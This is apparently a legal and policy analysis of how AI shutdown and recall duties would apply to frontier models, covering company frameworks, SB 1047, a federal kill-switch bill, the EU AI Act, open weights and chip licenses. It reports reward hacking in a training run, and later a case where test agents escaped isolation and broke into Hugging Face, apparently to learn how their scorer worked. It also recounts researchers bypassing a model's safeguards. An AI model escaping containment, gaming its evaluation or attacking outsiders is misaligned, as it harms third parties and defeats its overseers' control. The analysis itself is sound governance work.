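OpenAI's Preparedness Framework recognizes that a model might resist shutdown. It lists this ability, along with the abilities to replicate and acquire resources, as a research subject that the company may later track formally. But the 2025 version gave safety drills lower priority in favor of continuous simulated attacks on the company's safeguards. These attacks can show that a safeguard fails, but they don't measure how quickly staff could withdraw a model.

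### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated to version 3.1 in April 2026, includes measures against the misuse of models after release. When the company assesses the remaining risk, it considers how likely someone is to circumvent or deactivate those measures, and what would happen if they did. As Perez reads the framework, the company's only response to an unacceptable risk is to decide before launch not to deploy the model. The framework does not provide for withdrawing the model if the measures fail later.

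Microsoft came closer in its 2022 Responsible AI Standard, which is not specific to frontier models. Developers must describe their plan for rolling back a system and their support for turning off features, including how long each takes to reach every endpoint. If evidence ever shows that a system does not suit its intended purpose, they must fix it, stop offering it for that purpose, or discontinue it. Perez does not count this as a duty to stop, because discontinuing is only one option. The timing requirement is still useful, and neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act has anything like it.

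| Promise | What the company would halt | Condition | Does it cover a model already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Development or deployment | The company can't keep risks below its own thresholds | Unclear |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025, since replaced) | Deployment and training, with deletion of weights in some cases | The company can't put required safeguards or adequate interim measures in place | Yes |
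| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Development and deployment | A highly capable model, and either a clear lead or competitors with strong safety measures | Only as something the company would consider |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Further development | A Critical capability without specified safeguards | Only through a review or an unspecified urgent reaction |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | Deployment | Unacceptable remaining risk | No |

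### Voluntary policies and legal duties

The EU's Code of Practice is firmer than any of the three current frameworks because it includes a commitment to withdraw or recall a model as necessary. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the code and with California's SB 53. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and says it includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

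If SB 53's duty to follow a published framework covers only the separate documents, California could not enforce a promise that appears only in a company's main policy. The law may also discourage specific promises, because a company that commits to a shutdown under stated conditions takes on a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer policy avoids.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

Anthropic has delayed its own work at least twice. In February 2026, it rolled back the training of its Mythos Preview model after finding reward hacking, in which the model earned high scores by exploiting flaws in how the training measured success. In April, it froze its production reinforcement learning environments, the tasks that models practice on. Perez reports that Anthropic disclosed both delays only at the end of August.

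Anthropic made both decisions itself, and both concerned training, so neither alone would have taken a model away from customers. The April freeze doesn't resemble either situation in which the current policy promises a delay, since those depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic was therefore willing to stop work when its policy did not clearly require it. That is encouraging, but outsiders could not have known about the delays, or noticed if Anthropic had decided against them.

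OpenAI's pause in early August followed its framework more closely. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, states that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet strengthened security controls, and moved the model to isolated test environments with restricted access to networks and tools. Other work on Astra continued, including, as Perez notes, its development.

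This was arguably consistent with the Preparedness Framework. The promise to halt development applies to a model with a Critical capability, and OpenAI had found only that it could not rule out such a capability. For a model that OpenAI expects to reach the Critical level, the framework requires extra safeguards during development, which is roughly what OpenAI added. Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter on this point, because it required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was safely below it.

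Governments prompted two other interruptions. In June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the U.S. government's request, under protest, although its agreements with the government were voluntary. That month, Anthropic stopped public access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were already in use, but it did so after an export-control order, not because of a promise in its policy.

### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

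In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies and coordinating checkpoints as models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to admitting outside evaluators. Perez objects that these plans address the pace of development but not how to stop a system already in operation. Evaluators with enough access could at least tell whether a company had kept its promises. Nobody outside Anthropic could do that during its delays in February and April.

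President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, a broader commitment to outside checks. Under the accord, each company should have four layers of controls and audits: internal controls, an internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. On legislation, the signatories agreed only that it may eventually make sense to write these steps into law. The accord does not provide for stopping a model, so an auditor who found a running model dangerous could report this to the company but would have no power to force a shutdown.

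## What happens when someone else holds or runs the weights?

When a model's weights are on other people's machines, a shutdown rule needs a test for whose copies count. SB 1047 used control as the test. The AI Kill Switch Act's test is who operates a model, offers it to others and earns money from it. The EU's definition of recall depends on whether someone has made a system available to deployers.

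The table applies all three to the six copies of one model, assuming the developer meets the cost and revenue thresholds. "Text" means the answer follows from the wording, and "reading" means it depends on interpretation.

| Copy | SB 1047: must the developer be able to stop it? | AI Kill Switch Act: must anyone be able to stop it? | EU AI Act: can a recall cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unfinished training run | Yes (text) | Only if the training involves inference (reading) | No (text) |
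| 2. Copy on machines the developer owns or rents | Yes (text if owned, reading if rented) | Yes (text) | Yes, where it serves deployers in the EU (reading) |
| 3. Copy that a cloud company serves under contract | Depends on the contract (reading) | Yes: the developer, the cloud company or both (reading) | Yes, where it serves deployers in the EU (reading) |
| 4. Fine-tuned version on a customer's machines | Probably not (reading) | Unclear for the developer; yes for a customer that sells access on a large scale (reading) | Probably (reading) |
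| 5. Copy downloaded after a public release | No (reading, with strong support) | The same as for copy 4 (reading) | Businesses' copies perhaps, home users' copies no (reading) |
| 6. Stolen copy | No (text) | Not in practice (reading) | Probably not (reading) |

### Training runs and rented machines

Copy 1 is the easiest case under SB 1047, because the definition of full shutdown includes the training of a covered model, with no requirement that the developer control the model. A developer would have needed to be able to stop its training run even on someone else's computers.

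The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) made the developer's duty for finished copies depend on control, which it did not define. The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down resources running "models under the customer's control". These customers use somebody else's machines, so legislators evidently believed that a company can control a model on hardware it rents. The security rules support this reading, because they required a developer to protect the derivatives it controlled against unauthorized access. If renting a server ended control, the developer could have left the weights on that server unprotected.

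### When a cloud company serves the model

A cloud company that sells access to someone else's model does more than rent out hardware, because its own staff start and stop the instances. Under the bill, whether the developer still controlled that copy would have depended on its contract with the host. If the developer kept remote access and could end every instance itself, it would have controlled the copy on any sensible reading. If the contract only required the host to stop within four hours of a request, the developer would have had a legal right to a shutdown but no way to carry it out itself. A court could have ruled either way in that case, though the bill's purpose favors finding control where the developer can reliably bring about a stop.

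A contract that the developer could cancel only on 90 days' notice is a harder case. If the right to cancel counted as control, the developer would have been breaking the law from the first day, since it had to be able to shut down "promptly". If it didn't count, the developer would have had no duty to be able to stop the copy at all. Careful developers would therefore have had reason to negotiate emergency stop clauses.

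A developer could have used such a contract to have a host carry out the stop, but not to make the host liable if the developer had failed to build the capability. The bill would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products.

An odd but literal reading of the definition would also have given some hosts their own shutdown duty. The definition covers derivatives controlled by "a developer", without specifying that it must be the developer of the model in question. A cloud company that trained a covered model itself was also a developer, and every copy of a competitor's covered model on its servers was arguably a derivative that it controlled. It would then have needed the ability to stop those copies too. Legislators probably didn't plan this, but it would have put the duty on the company operating the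 machines.

### A host under the federal bill

The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of a covered entity does not require the company to have developed anything, so it is broader than the duty on developers that Perez describes. A host meets the first two conditions because it operates the model and makes it available through a hosted service. It is covered if it also meets the revenue condition.

For example, customers might pay a cloud company $900 million a year for access to a model, and the cloud company might pass $400 million of that to the developer. If the developer earns nothing else from the model, the cloud company is a covered entity and the developer is not. If the cloud company passes on $600 million instead, and the developer also offers the model through its own service, both are covered. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then send an emergency order to either company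 or both. The bill doesn't set out how the two should coordinate, which matters if one stops its instances and assumes the other has done the same.

The capability duty concerns a covered technology "of such covered entity". The bill never makes ownership a condition of being covered, so this phrase most naturally refers to the technology that the company operates and sells. A host might object that the model belongs to the developer, but this argument is weak.

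### Who receives a recall

The EU's definition of recall covers only systems that have been made available to deployers, so it excludes copy 1 and any instances that a developer runs only for its own research. For copy 3, the European Commission would send its request to the model's provider, which would have to get the host to act. How quickly the provider could do that again depends on its contract with the host.

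As Perez explains, the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and assistance it needs to comply with the Act. The agreement doesn't have to cover their obligations to each other if the system has to be shut down. A sensible provider would include those obligations anyway, but if it doesn't, an authority that orders a recall may find that no one has agreed to carry it out.

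National authorities may be able to reach copies 4 and 5 another way. A business that builds a high-risk system on someone else's weights and sells it under its own name can be the provider of that system, so a national authority can deal with the business directly, without the original developer's help. This works only for businesses that the authority can identify, and it depends more on the system's purpose than on how dangerous the underlying model is.

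### Revoking a customer's license

A developer that has licensed weights to a customer normally can't end the customer's processes, but it may be able to make further use of the weights unlawful. California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) is an example of a statute that can strengthen this power. The relevant rules took effect on August 2, 2026.

An AI provider must revoke a license within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer include a required disclosure of where its content came from. The licensee must then stop using the system. The attorney general, a county counsel or a city attorney can sue to enforce these duties.

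The most useful part of SB 942 is the licensee's own duty to stop using the system. Under an ordinary contract, a customer that ignores a revocation is in a private dispute with the developer, which may not want to sue a large client. SB 942 makes continued use a breach of public law as well. But a person still has to turn the system off, and the statute provides no technical means of ensuring this. As Perez points out, revoking one license also leaves the system running wherever else the provider has licensed it.

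SB 942 would not help with a customer that removed a model's safeguards against building weapons and left the labeling in place. But legislators could reuse its structure for more serious dangers. A law could require a developer that receives a shutdown order to revoke every license to the model within a day, and require each licensee to stop using the model and confirm that it has stopped. This would work well for copy 4, because the developer knows who its customers are. It would work much less well for copy 5, because a developer usually can't identify everyone who downloaded a public release, and some common open-source licenses, such as Apache 2.0, are irrevocable by their terms. Revocation also would not apply to someone who stole the weights, because they never had a license.

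Under SB 1047, the power to revoke a license probably would not have amounted to control, since the developer could neither stop the customer's processors nor check whether they had stopped. A customer that fine-tuned the model extensively enough to create a new covered model would have had its own shutdown duty. A customer that spent $2 million on fine-tuning would not have had that duty, so quite possibly nobody would have had to be able to stop its copy. The federal bill has a similar gap for a bank that runs a licensed model only for its own staff, because the bank doesn't make the model available to anyone else.

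### What SB 1047 required of computing clusters

SB 1047 partly filled these gaps by placing a separate duty on companies that operate computing clusters. The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines with fast connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, the smallest such cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform the 10²⁶ operations in the bill's definition of a covered model.

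When a customer used computing resources sufficient to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources the customer was using to train or operate models. This applied to all of the customer's models, not only covered models, regardless of who had developed them. If a company ran a downloaded open-weight model, or a thief ran a stolen model, on a large enough part of a rented cluster, the operator had to be able to stop it, even though the developer did not.

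The phrase "full shutdown" fits this clause badly, because the bill's definition does not mention computing resources. The clause probably meant that the operator had to be able to stop the customer's work on the operator's machines, by cutting off the account or turning off the hardware. Either method would also interrupt anything harmless that the customer was running there.

It is less clear which customers the duty covered. Almost any computer could perform 10²⁶ operations if it ran for long enough, and the bill set no time limit. A customer renting a hundredth of a minimum-size cluster would need more than three years to perform that many. A court would probably have asked whether the customer could train a covered model during its rental, which would exclude most customers who only run models. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a customer could easily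 have run a dangerous copy while staying below the threshold.

The operator also had to collect the customer's identity, business purpose and payment details, assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and keep the internet addresses the customer used to access the cluster. These records would have identified the customer to cut off but not the model that customer was running, because the operator had to ask only about plans to train a covered model.

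The final bill also did not specify when an operator should use its shutdown capability, although the draft that the privacy committee considered in June 2024 had referred to a shutdown "in the event of an emergency". An operator could therefore have met its duty by being able to stop a customer, even if it then declined to do so. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* omits the capability and presents the operators' duties as know-your-customer rules.

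The penalties were small for companies of this size: up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations. But unlike a developer's penalties, they did not depend on harm or an imminent threat, so the attorney general could have fined an operator merely for lacking the capability.

### The dispute over open releases

In 2024, people feared that a shutdown duty would end open releases of frontier models, because developers cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Legislators responded in June by limiting the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled.

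That answered the fear but opened the bill to the opposite criticism, that it exempted the copies that are hardest to stop. If a developer runs 5,000 instances of a model and other people run 20,000 more from downloaded weights, the developer could end its own 5,000 and truthfully report a full shutdown while four-fifths of the instances kept running. The public would reasonably expect a "full" shutdown to include those instances too.

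The criticism is correct about the result, but a broader duty would only have stopped developers from releasing weights. Legislators who want to stop releases should regulate them openly, because banning them through a shutdown duty that nobody can meet is confusing.

SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk and its duty of reasonable care also applied to published weights. Before releasing a model, a developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

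The tests had to account for changes that people might make afterwards, such as removing safeguards. A developer that hosts a model can keep its safeguards running on its own servers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if the safeguards fail. Someone who downloads the same model may be able to fine-tune the safeguards away. A model could therefore have been lawful to host but unlawful to publish, which gave supporters of open releases good reason to worry.

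The bill gave developers some protection. It did not count harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, or harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether a malicious user could have done the same damage without the model. A developer could have relied on these exclusions if its model added little to what was already public, but not if it was the first to publish a dangerous capability.

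The California Chamber of Commerce preferred to place liability on the user who intended the harm. That is fair for ordinary crimes, where the culprit can pay compensation or go to prison. It protects less against someone planning mass casualties, who may not be deterred by either, and it does not stop a copy that is already running.

The privacy committee described the dispute over openness as a trade-off. Outside researchers can study open tools, but people with bad intentions can alter them. Closed tools are harder to misuse, but independent experts can't inspect them. The committee could have added that somebody can turn a closed model off. This advantage matters more as models become more dangerous, and is the best reason to treat the two kinds of release differently.

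### The same problem in the federal bill

The AI Kill Switch Act reopens the dispute because it has no equivalent of the words "controlled by a developer". It would require a covered entity to be able to stop inference of its covered technology. If a company earns $2 billion a year from a hosted model and also publishes the weights, a literal reading could require it to be able to stop inference on every downloaded copy. The company could not do this, so under that reading it would be in breach for as long as those copies existed.

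A court would probably prefer a narrower reading, in which the company must stop only the inference it runs or can control. The emergency provisions give this reading some support. They require a company that receives an order to notify each operator and user "to the extent practicable", which suggests the drafters knew that the company might not be able to reach some operators. But the reading remains uncertain, which is a problem for a company deciding whether to publish weights.

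The bill from the U.S. House of Representatives leaves much of this to the Secretary. In updating the definitions of covered entity and covered technology, the Secretary must consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available", but the bill does not specify how this should affect the definitions. A Secretary might exempt open-weight models because their developers can't stop them, or bring more of them under the law because nobody else can either. California's legislators argued publicly over this question for months, while the federal bill would give the Secretary 90 days to settle it. Congress could remove the uncertainty by adding three or four words about control.

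The current definition would not cover a developer that publishes weights if it earns no revenue from them. A download also may not count as a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism." But another company that hosted the same weights and earned $500 million a year from them would need a shutdown capability. The bill would therefore reach some copies that SB 1047's developer duty would have missed, and those copies have the most users. It would not cover small commercial operators or individuals.

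### Stolen weights

Neither bill gives anyone a direct way to stop a thief. SB 1047 focused on prevention, through its security requirements, and on warning, by requiring developers to report incidents such as the theft or escape of a model's weights.

Under the federal bill, a loss of control includes a model obtaining its own weights without authorization, but not a human stealing them. Theft is not otherwise a covered incident, so the Secretary could not issue an emergency order because of a theft alone. This gap matters less because the order would go to the developer and shut down only the legitimate copies. It would be more useful to send the developer's information about the theft to cloud companies that might unknowingly be running the stolen model.

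### How much time a shutdown buys

The practical value of stopping a closed model depends on how far open-weight models trail it. Suppose a government shuts down a closed model in March because it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and open-weight models are eight months behind. By November, anyone may be able to download a model with the same ability. The shutdown gives the government eight months, enough time to tighten controls on laboratory suppliers, but it doesn't remove the danger. A two-month lag would leave little time to do anything.

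Officials deciding whether a shutdown is worthwhile should compare models on the specific dangerous ability, because the average lag on general tests is only a rough guide. An open-weight model could be a year behind at writing software but only weeks behind at the task that worried the government. A long lag makes shutdown duties on hosted models more valuable, while a short one strengthens the case for acting before weights are published.

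### Removing a model from download sites

One proposed remedy is to require sites that distribute models to remove dangerous ones. Perez found no instrument in his survey addressed to these sites. The closest is a provision in China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services that requires app stores to reject or remove offending apps, but it covers consumer apps, not the models they run on.

Removing the weights from a hosting site would stop new downloads there and would probably help most in the first hours after a release, before many people have copies. It might also interrupt some services that fetch the weights from the site whenever they start a new instance. The site could use its records to warn account holders who had downloaded the model, which the developer may be unable to do.

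Removing a model from a hosting site does not affect copies already on other machines, and anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere. A legal duty to remove models would make sense as a cheap, fast first step, as long as legislators don't mistake it for a shutdown. It would also need an appeals process, because a wrongful removal could cut off thousands of researchers and businesses at once.

### Orders to cloud companies

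A second remedy is to give the companies that supply computing power a duty like the one in SB 1047 to maintain the capacity to shut systems down, and to let a public authority order them to use that capacity. Perez proposes both. His duty would apply to whoever controls each place where a system can be stopped, and his emergency authority would cover the infrastructure those systems run on.

Some evidence suggests that cutting off infrastructure can work. Of the 241 incidents in Perez's data in which something stopped a harmful system, 34 involved a stop at the infrastructure level, slightly more than the 32 in which a technical control built into the system stopped it in real time. Most of the incidents did not involve frontier models, so they are weak evidence of how often a cloud company could stop one. But they show that suppliers sometimes end a harmful use even where no law could compel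 them to.

For downloaded and stolen copies, a cloud company may be the only party that is both easy to find and able to act, but it has difficulty knowing which customer to stop. Identity checks show who is renting the machines, but the company may not recognize the weights because a customer can rename a model, fine-tune it or encrypt its data. Requiring the company to inspect every customer's work would be intrusive and might still miss the customer running the model. A more reasonable rule would require the company to stop a particular account when an authority or the developer has identified it.

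An operator of a downloaded model can also buy its own hardware or rent it in another country. Perez compares the coordination problem to that of containing the Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together voluntarily to contain it, and one participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Stopping a dangerous model running on many companies' machines would require similar cooperation, which a law could make compulsory at least among the firms in one country.

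The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have had a new state division describe which AI safety events were likely to amount to a state of emergency, and what the governor could order in response. Those orders might have applied to people who only held or ran a copy of a model, whom the rest of the bill mostly did not regulate. When a copy is outside the developer's control, a power to order whoever is running it to stop makes more sense than another duty on the developer.

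### Off-switches in chips

The most ambitious proposals would build shutdown mechanisms into AI chips. Perez cites Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, who in 2024 proposed operating licenses for chips. A security module on each chip would tie the chip's operation to a license key that someone has to renew periodically. James Petrie and Aarne later described firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) that would need occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep the chip working.

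If chips needed a periodically renewed license to keep running, an authority could stop them by withholding the next renewal. It wouldn't need the operator's cooperation or even a connection to the chips at that moment. In principle, this could stop a stolen copy of a model, if the thief was using licensed chips and the authority knew which ones to refuse.

The length of a chip's license determines how quickly an authority can stop the chip by refusing to renew it. With a 30-day license, a chip that renewed yesterday could run for another 29 days after the authority decided to stop it. A one-day license would allow a much faster stop, but a failure in the renewal system could then cut off hospitals and other lawful users within a day. A regulator could reduce that risk by allowing longer licenses for critical services, but stopping their chips would then take longer.

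A license of this kind applies to a chip, not to a model. The chip would not need to detect the dangerous weights, but refusing its license would also stop everything else running on it. The authority would still need evidence of which chips the operator was using. Without it, the authority could only refuse licenses for a large group of chips or let the model keep running.

Chip controls would also take years to take effect, because processors already in use generally lack the required module. People could move a downloaded model to older chips or to chips from a manufacturer that didn't take part. An owner with physical access could try to disable the mechanism, and firmware alone may be easier to replace than a control built into the chip's circuits. These limits matter less for the largest systems, which need many modern processors, than for a model that fits on a few old ones.

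Perez notes that the scheme depends on who decides whether to renew a license and on what evidence. An authority with this power could stop lawful computing as easily as dangerous models, so the concerns about government abuse of a kill switch apply more strongly here. Withholding a license would have no effect on someone who already has the weights and enough unlicensed hardware to run them.

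## How would the definitions have applied to the incidents of 2026?

This section applies the definitions to two incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, a developer's agents attacked another company, which did not know at first whose agents they were. In the other, a government order led a developer to withdraw two models, although nobody had publicly shown that either had caused harm. Neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act was in force at the time, so the analysis below is hypothetical and assumes that both were.

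### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and ran them without direct internet access. Perez recounts that some 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

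OpenAI (2026) at first said the models were trying to get the test's answers. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that examined the agents' behavior, later concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to customers, and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

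Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own machines without knowing which model the attacker was using. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the intruder had moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company closed the way in, removed the intruder and replaced the stolen credentials. It couldn't tell whether the model was a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one.

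According to Perez, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. The public learned of this on July 21, when OpenAI named its models as the source (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

### What a full shutdown would have stopped

If both models met SB 1047's cost and computing thresholds, OpenAI would have needed the ability to stop every instance in the test. It controlled those instances, and the definition of full shutdown has no exception for tests or unreleased models. OpenAI would also have needed the ability to stop the agent programs, since a copy combined with other software is a derivative.

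The ability to carry out a full shutdown would not have ended the attack by itself. Someone at OpenAI also had to know of a reason to use it, and SB 1047 let the developer choose the conditions for a shutdown. If OpenAI's protocol had required a shutdown whenever a model attacked another company, it would have had no practical effect until OpenAI discovered that its model was responsible. Requiring a shutdown whenever agents left their test environment would have been much more useful, because OpenAI could have checked for that on its own machines.

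Two earlier events had been warnings of this kind. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents used an internal software service to communicate in unexpected ways in May, and in early July agents compromised the same service and caused an outage. A well-written protocol might have required at least a pause after the outage.

The definition could also have been too broad, since a literal reading would have required OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from its customers as well. According to OpenAI's report, the safeguards in its products would have detected the agents' behavior as unsafe, which is a good reason to treat the public version differently. The narrower reading, under which a developer can shut down particular derivatives, is more sensible here.

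### What the agents left behind

An agent that breaks into a computer can leave software there that keeps running after the model that wrote it has stopped. Hugging Face had to clear the agents' footholds from its own systems and rebuild the affected machines, which OpenAI could not have done by ending inference.

SB 1047's definition does not cover a small program that a model wrote and left on someone else's server. The program is not a copy of the model, so it isn't a derivative, and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's machines anyway. The AI Kill Switch Act covers software that operates autonomously by means of AI, but a leftover program that no longer receives anything from a model probably doesn't fit that description. A company could therefore truthfully confirm a shutdown while a program its model wrote was still running on someone else's server.

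The federal bill would require notice to a model's operators and users, but not to the owners of machines that the model had entered, who need the information most. OpenAI contacted other affected services on its own initiative after finding that the agents had used accounts on four of them. Legislators could require such notice, including what a model did on victims' systems and what it may have left there.

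### Does a test that escapes still count as a test?

The AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from both its covered incidents and its definition of a loss of control. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so an emergency order might have depended on how far this exclusion extends.

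OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument that it covers the whole event, because the evaluation was still running and the agents were still working on the problems OpenAI had set them. The U.S. House bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that, among other things, takes place "in a controlled environment". But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", which must include some testing that isn't red-teaming. A lawyer could argue that when the agents got out, the test stopped being red-teaming but remained structured testing.

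The opposing argument is that the incident counts because it occurred outside testing. Breaking into another company's production systems was not part of the test OpenAI had designed, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. OpenAI describes the models' actions as unintended and says the models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them. A judge could also read "other structured testing" as requiring a controlled environment, as the defined term beside it does.

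The narrower reading of the exclusion fits its purpose better. Companies need to be able to provoke bad behavior in a laboratory without reporting each staged failure to the government. That need does not justify excluding an attack on an outsider, and a broad exclusion would exempt some of the most serious escapes only because they started in a laboratory.

A court might also divide the event by location. The agents' actions inside the test environment would then count as testing, and their actions at Hugging Face would not. Their actions on OpenAI's research network would be harder to classify, because the agents had left the test environment but OpenAI both ran the test and owned the machines. Congress could settle most of this by ending the testing exclusion once a model affects a system whose owner has not agreed to the test.

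The drafters may not have considered such a case. The House text is date-stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI explained it. However, Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company* reports that the sponsors cited the breach when they introduced the bill, and Reason relays concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

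### Would the Kill Switch Act have applied at all?

Even without the exclusion, the attack would have had to fit one of the bill's four kinds of covered incident. No public account mentions deaths or $100 million in damage, so the most likely fit is a loss of control, which requires that the models pursued an unintended goal. Adam Thierer disputes that they did, telling Reason that, by most accounts, the system "was directed to do something, and then did it".

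He has a point about the goal, since OpenAI had told the models to find and exploit weaknesses. But it had not told them to study the scorer or attack a company outside the test. The bill's examples of a loss of control also include a model altering safety restrictions without authorization, which is at least close to breaking out of an isolated environment. A court would probably find a loss of control here.

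The definition of a covered entity is a bigger obstacle. If a court applied the revenue condition to each model separately, both models might have failed to qualify. The prototype had no customers, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. The bill would apply only if OpenAI's revenue from older models brought its newer ones under the law.

An order would in any case have come too late to stop the attack. The Secretary of Homeland Security would not have known which company to send it to until OpenAI traced the agents, and by then Hugging Face had removed them. The order could still have required OpenAI to stop the prototype and preserve the evidence.

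### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations working on cyber defense.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received the directive to suspend access for foreign nationals in the United States and abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a U.S. official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. According to Perez, the government never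 published the directive or stated its legal basis.

Americans lost access too because the order took effect immediately and, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. If so, this suggests that a frontier developer can withdraw a model from the public in an evening, which would be a useful benchmark for a word like "promptly".

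The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model" used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow bypass. It argued that applying that standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new frontier releases. Anthropic later reported that its own tests supported its claim that other public models had comparable abilities. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's AI testing center agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

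Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted it to rest on a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The AI Kill Switch Act would create a process, but it probably would not cover this case, because people bypassed the safeguards and the bill's example is a model that alters its own restrictions.

### Was ending access a shutdown?

The suspension was almost certainly not a full shutdown under SB 1047's definition. Anthropic trained and tested a new safeguard for Fable 5 during the suspension, which it could hardly have done without running the model, and it did not announce any halt to training. In the press, however, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described a mandate that "forces a shutdown of top-tier systems".

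Amazon, Google and Microsoft had offered Fable 5 through their cloud services, and after the withdrawal Anthropic wrote that it would "re-enable access" there. This suggests that Anthropic could end access through these hosts, whether by technical means or by agreement. If so, SB 1047 would probably have treated the hosted copies as under Anthropic's control.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act's definitions, Anthropic's action would count as terminating user access but not as stopping inference, because the bill makes no exception for a company's own use. The bill would also require companies to be able to suspend particular users, but not to know their nationality, so a similar order could again force a company to cut off everyone.

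The EU's definition of recall fits the withdrawal better because it includes disabling the use of a system that deployers already have, and sets no minimum duration. Anthropic's complaint about a recall would therefore have been close to legally accurate in Europe, at least for its business customers there.

The same definitions give different answers for the two stops in the Hugging Face case:

| What someone stopped | SB 1047: full shutdown? | AI Kill Switch Act: which action? | EU AI Act: recall? |
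|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face removed the agents from its machines | No, the models could keep running at OpenAI | None | No |
| OpenAI deactivated the prototype | Probably, for that model alone | Stopping inference, and probably shutting down | No, because deployers never had it |
| Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | Terminating user access | Probably, for business customers |

The measure that ended the attack on Hugging Face is the only one that fits none of the three definitions, because they all concern what happens to a model and Hugging Face had no access to the model.

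### Keeping the weights or deleting them

OpenAI reported on July 28 that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It did not report deleting the weights. Keeping them was probably the right choice, because investigators may need to run a model again to learn why it behaved as it did.

The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve a system's weights and operating records would apply only after an emergency order. The bill sets no end date for that duty. It also sets no security standard for the stored weights, which is a serious omission when the model has just broken into another company. SB 1047 had no such duty, so a developer could have deleted the weights and much of the evidence on the day of a full shutdown.

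American regulators have also ordered companies to delete models. The Federal Trade Commission found that Everalbum, which ran a photo app, had trained a face-recognition model on users' photographs without proper consent. Its 2021 order gave the company 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with the biometric data. As Perez explains, an order to stop collecting photographs, or even to destroy them, would have left the company with the model. A later order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required deletion and banned the company from using facial recognition in its stores for five years.

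Deletion is hard to verify because a company can copy weights quickly and an outsider can't easily confirm that no copy remains. The FTC relied on a sworn statement from each company. Because a frontier model is easy to hide and far more valuable than a set of photographs, a regulator would want inspections as well.

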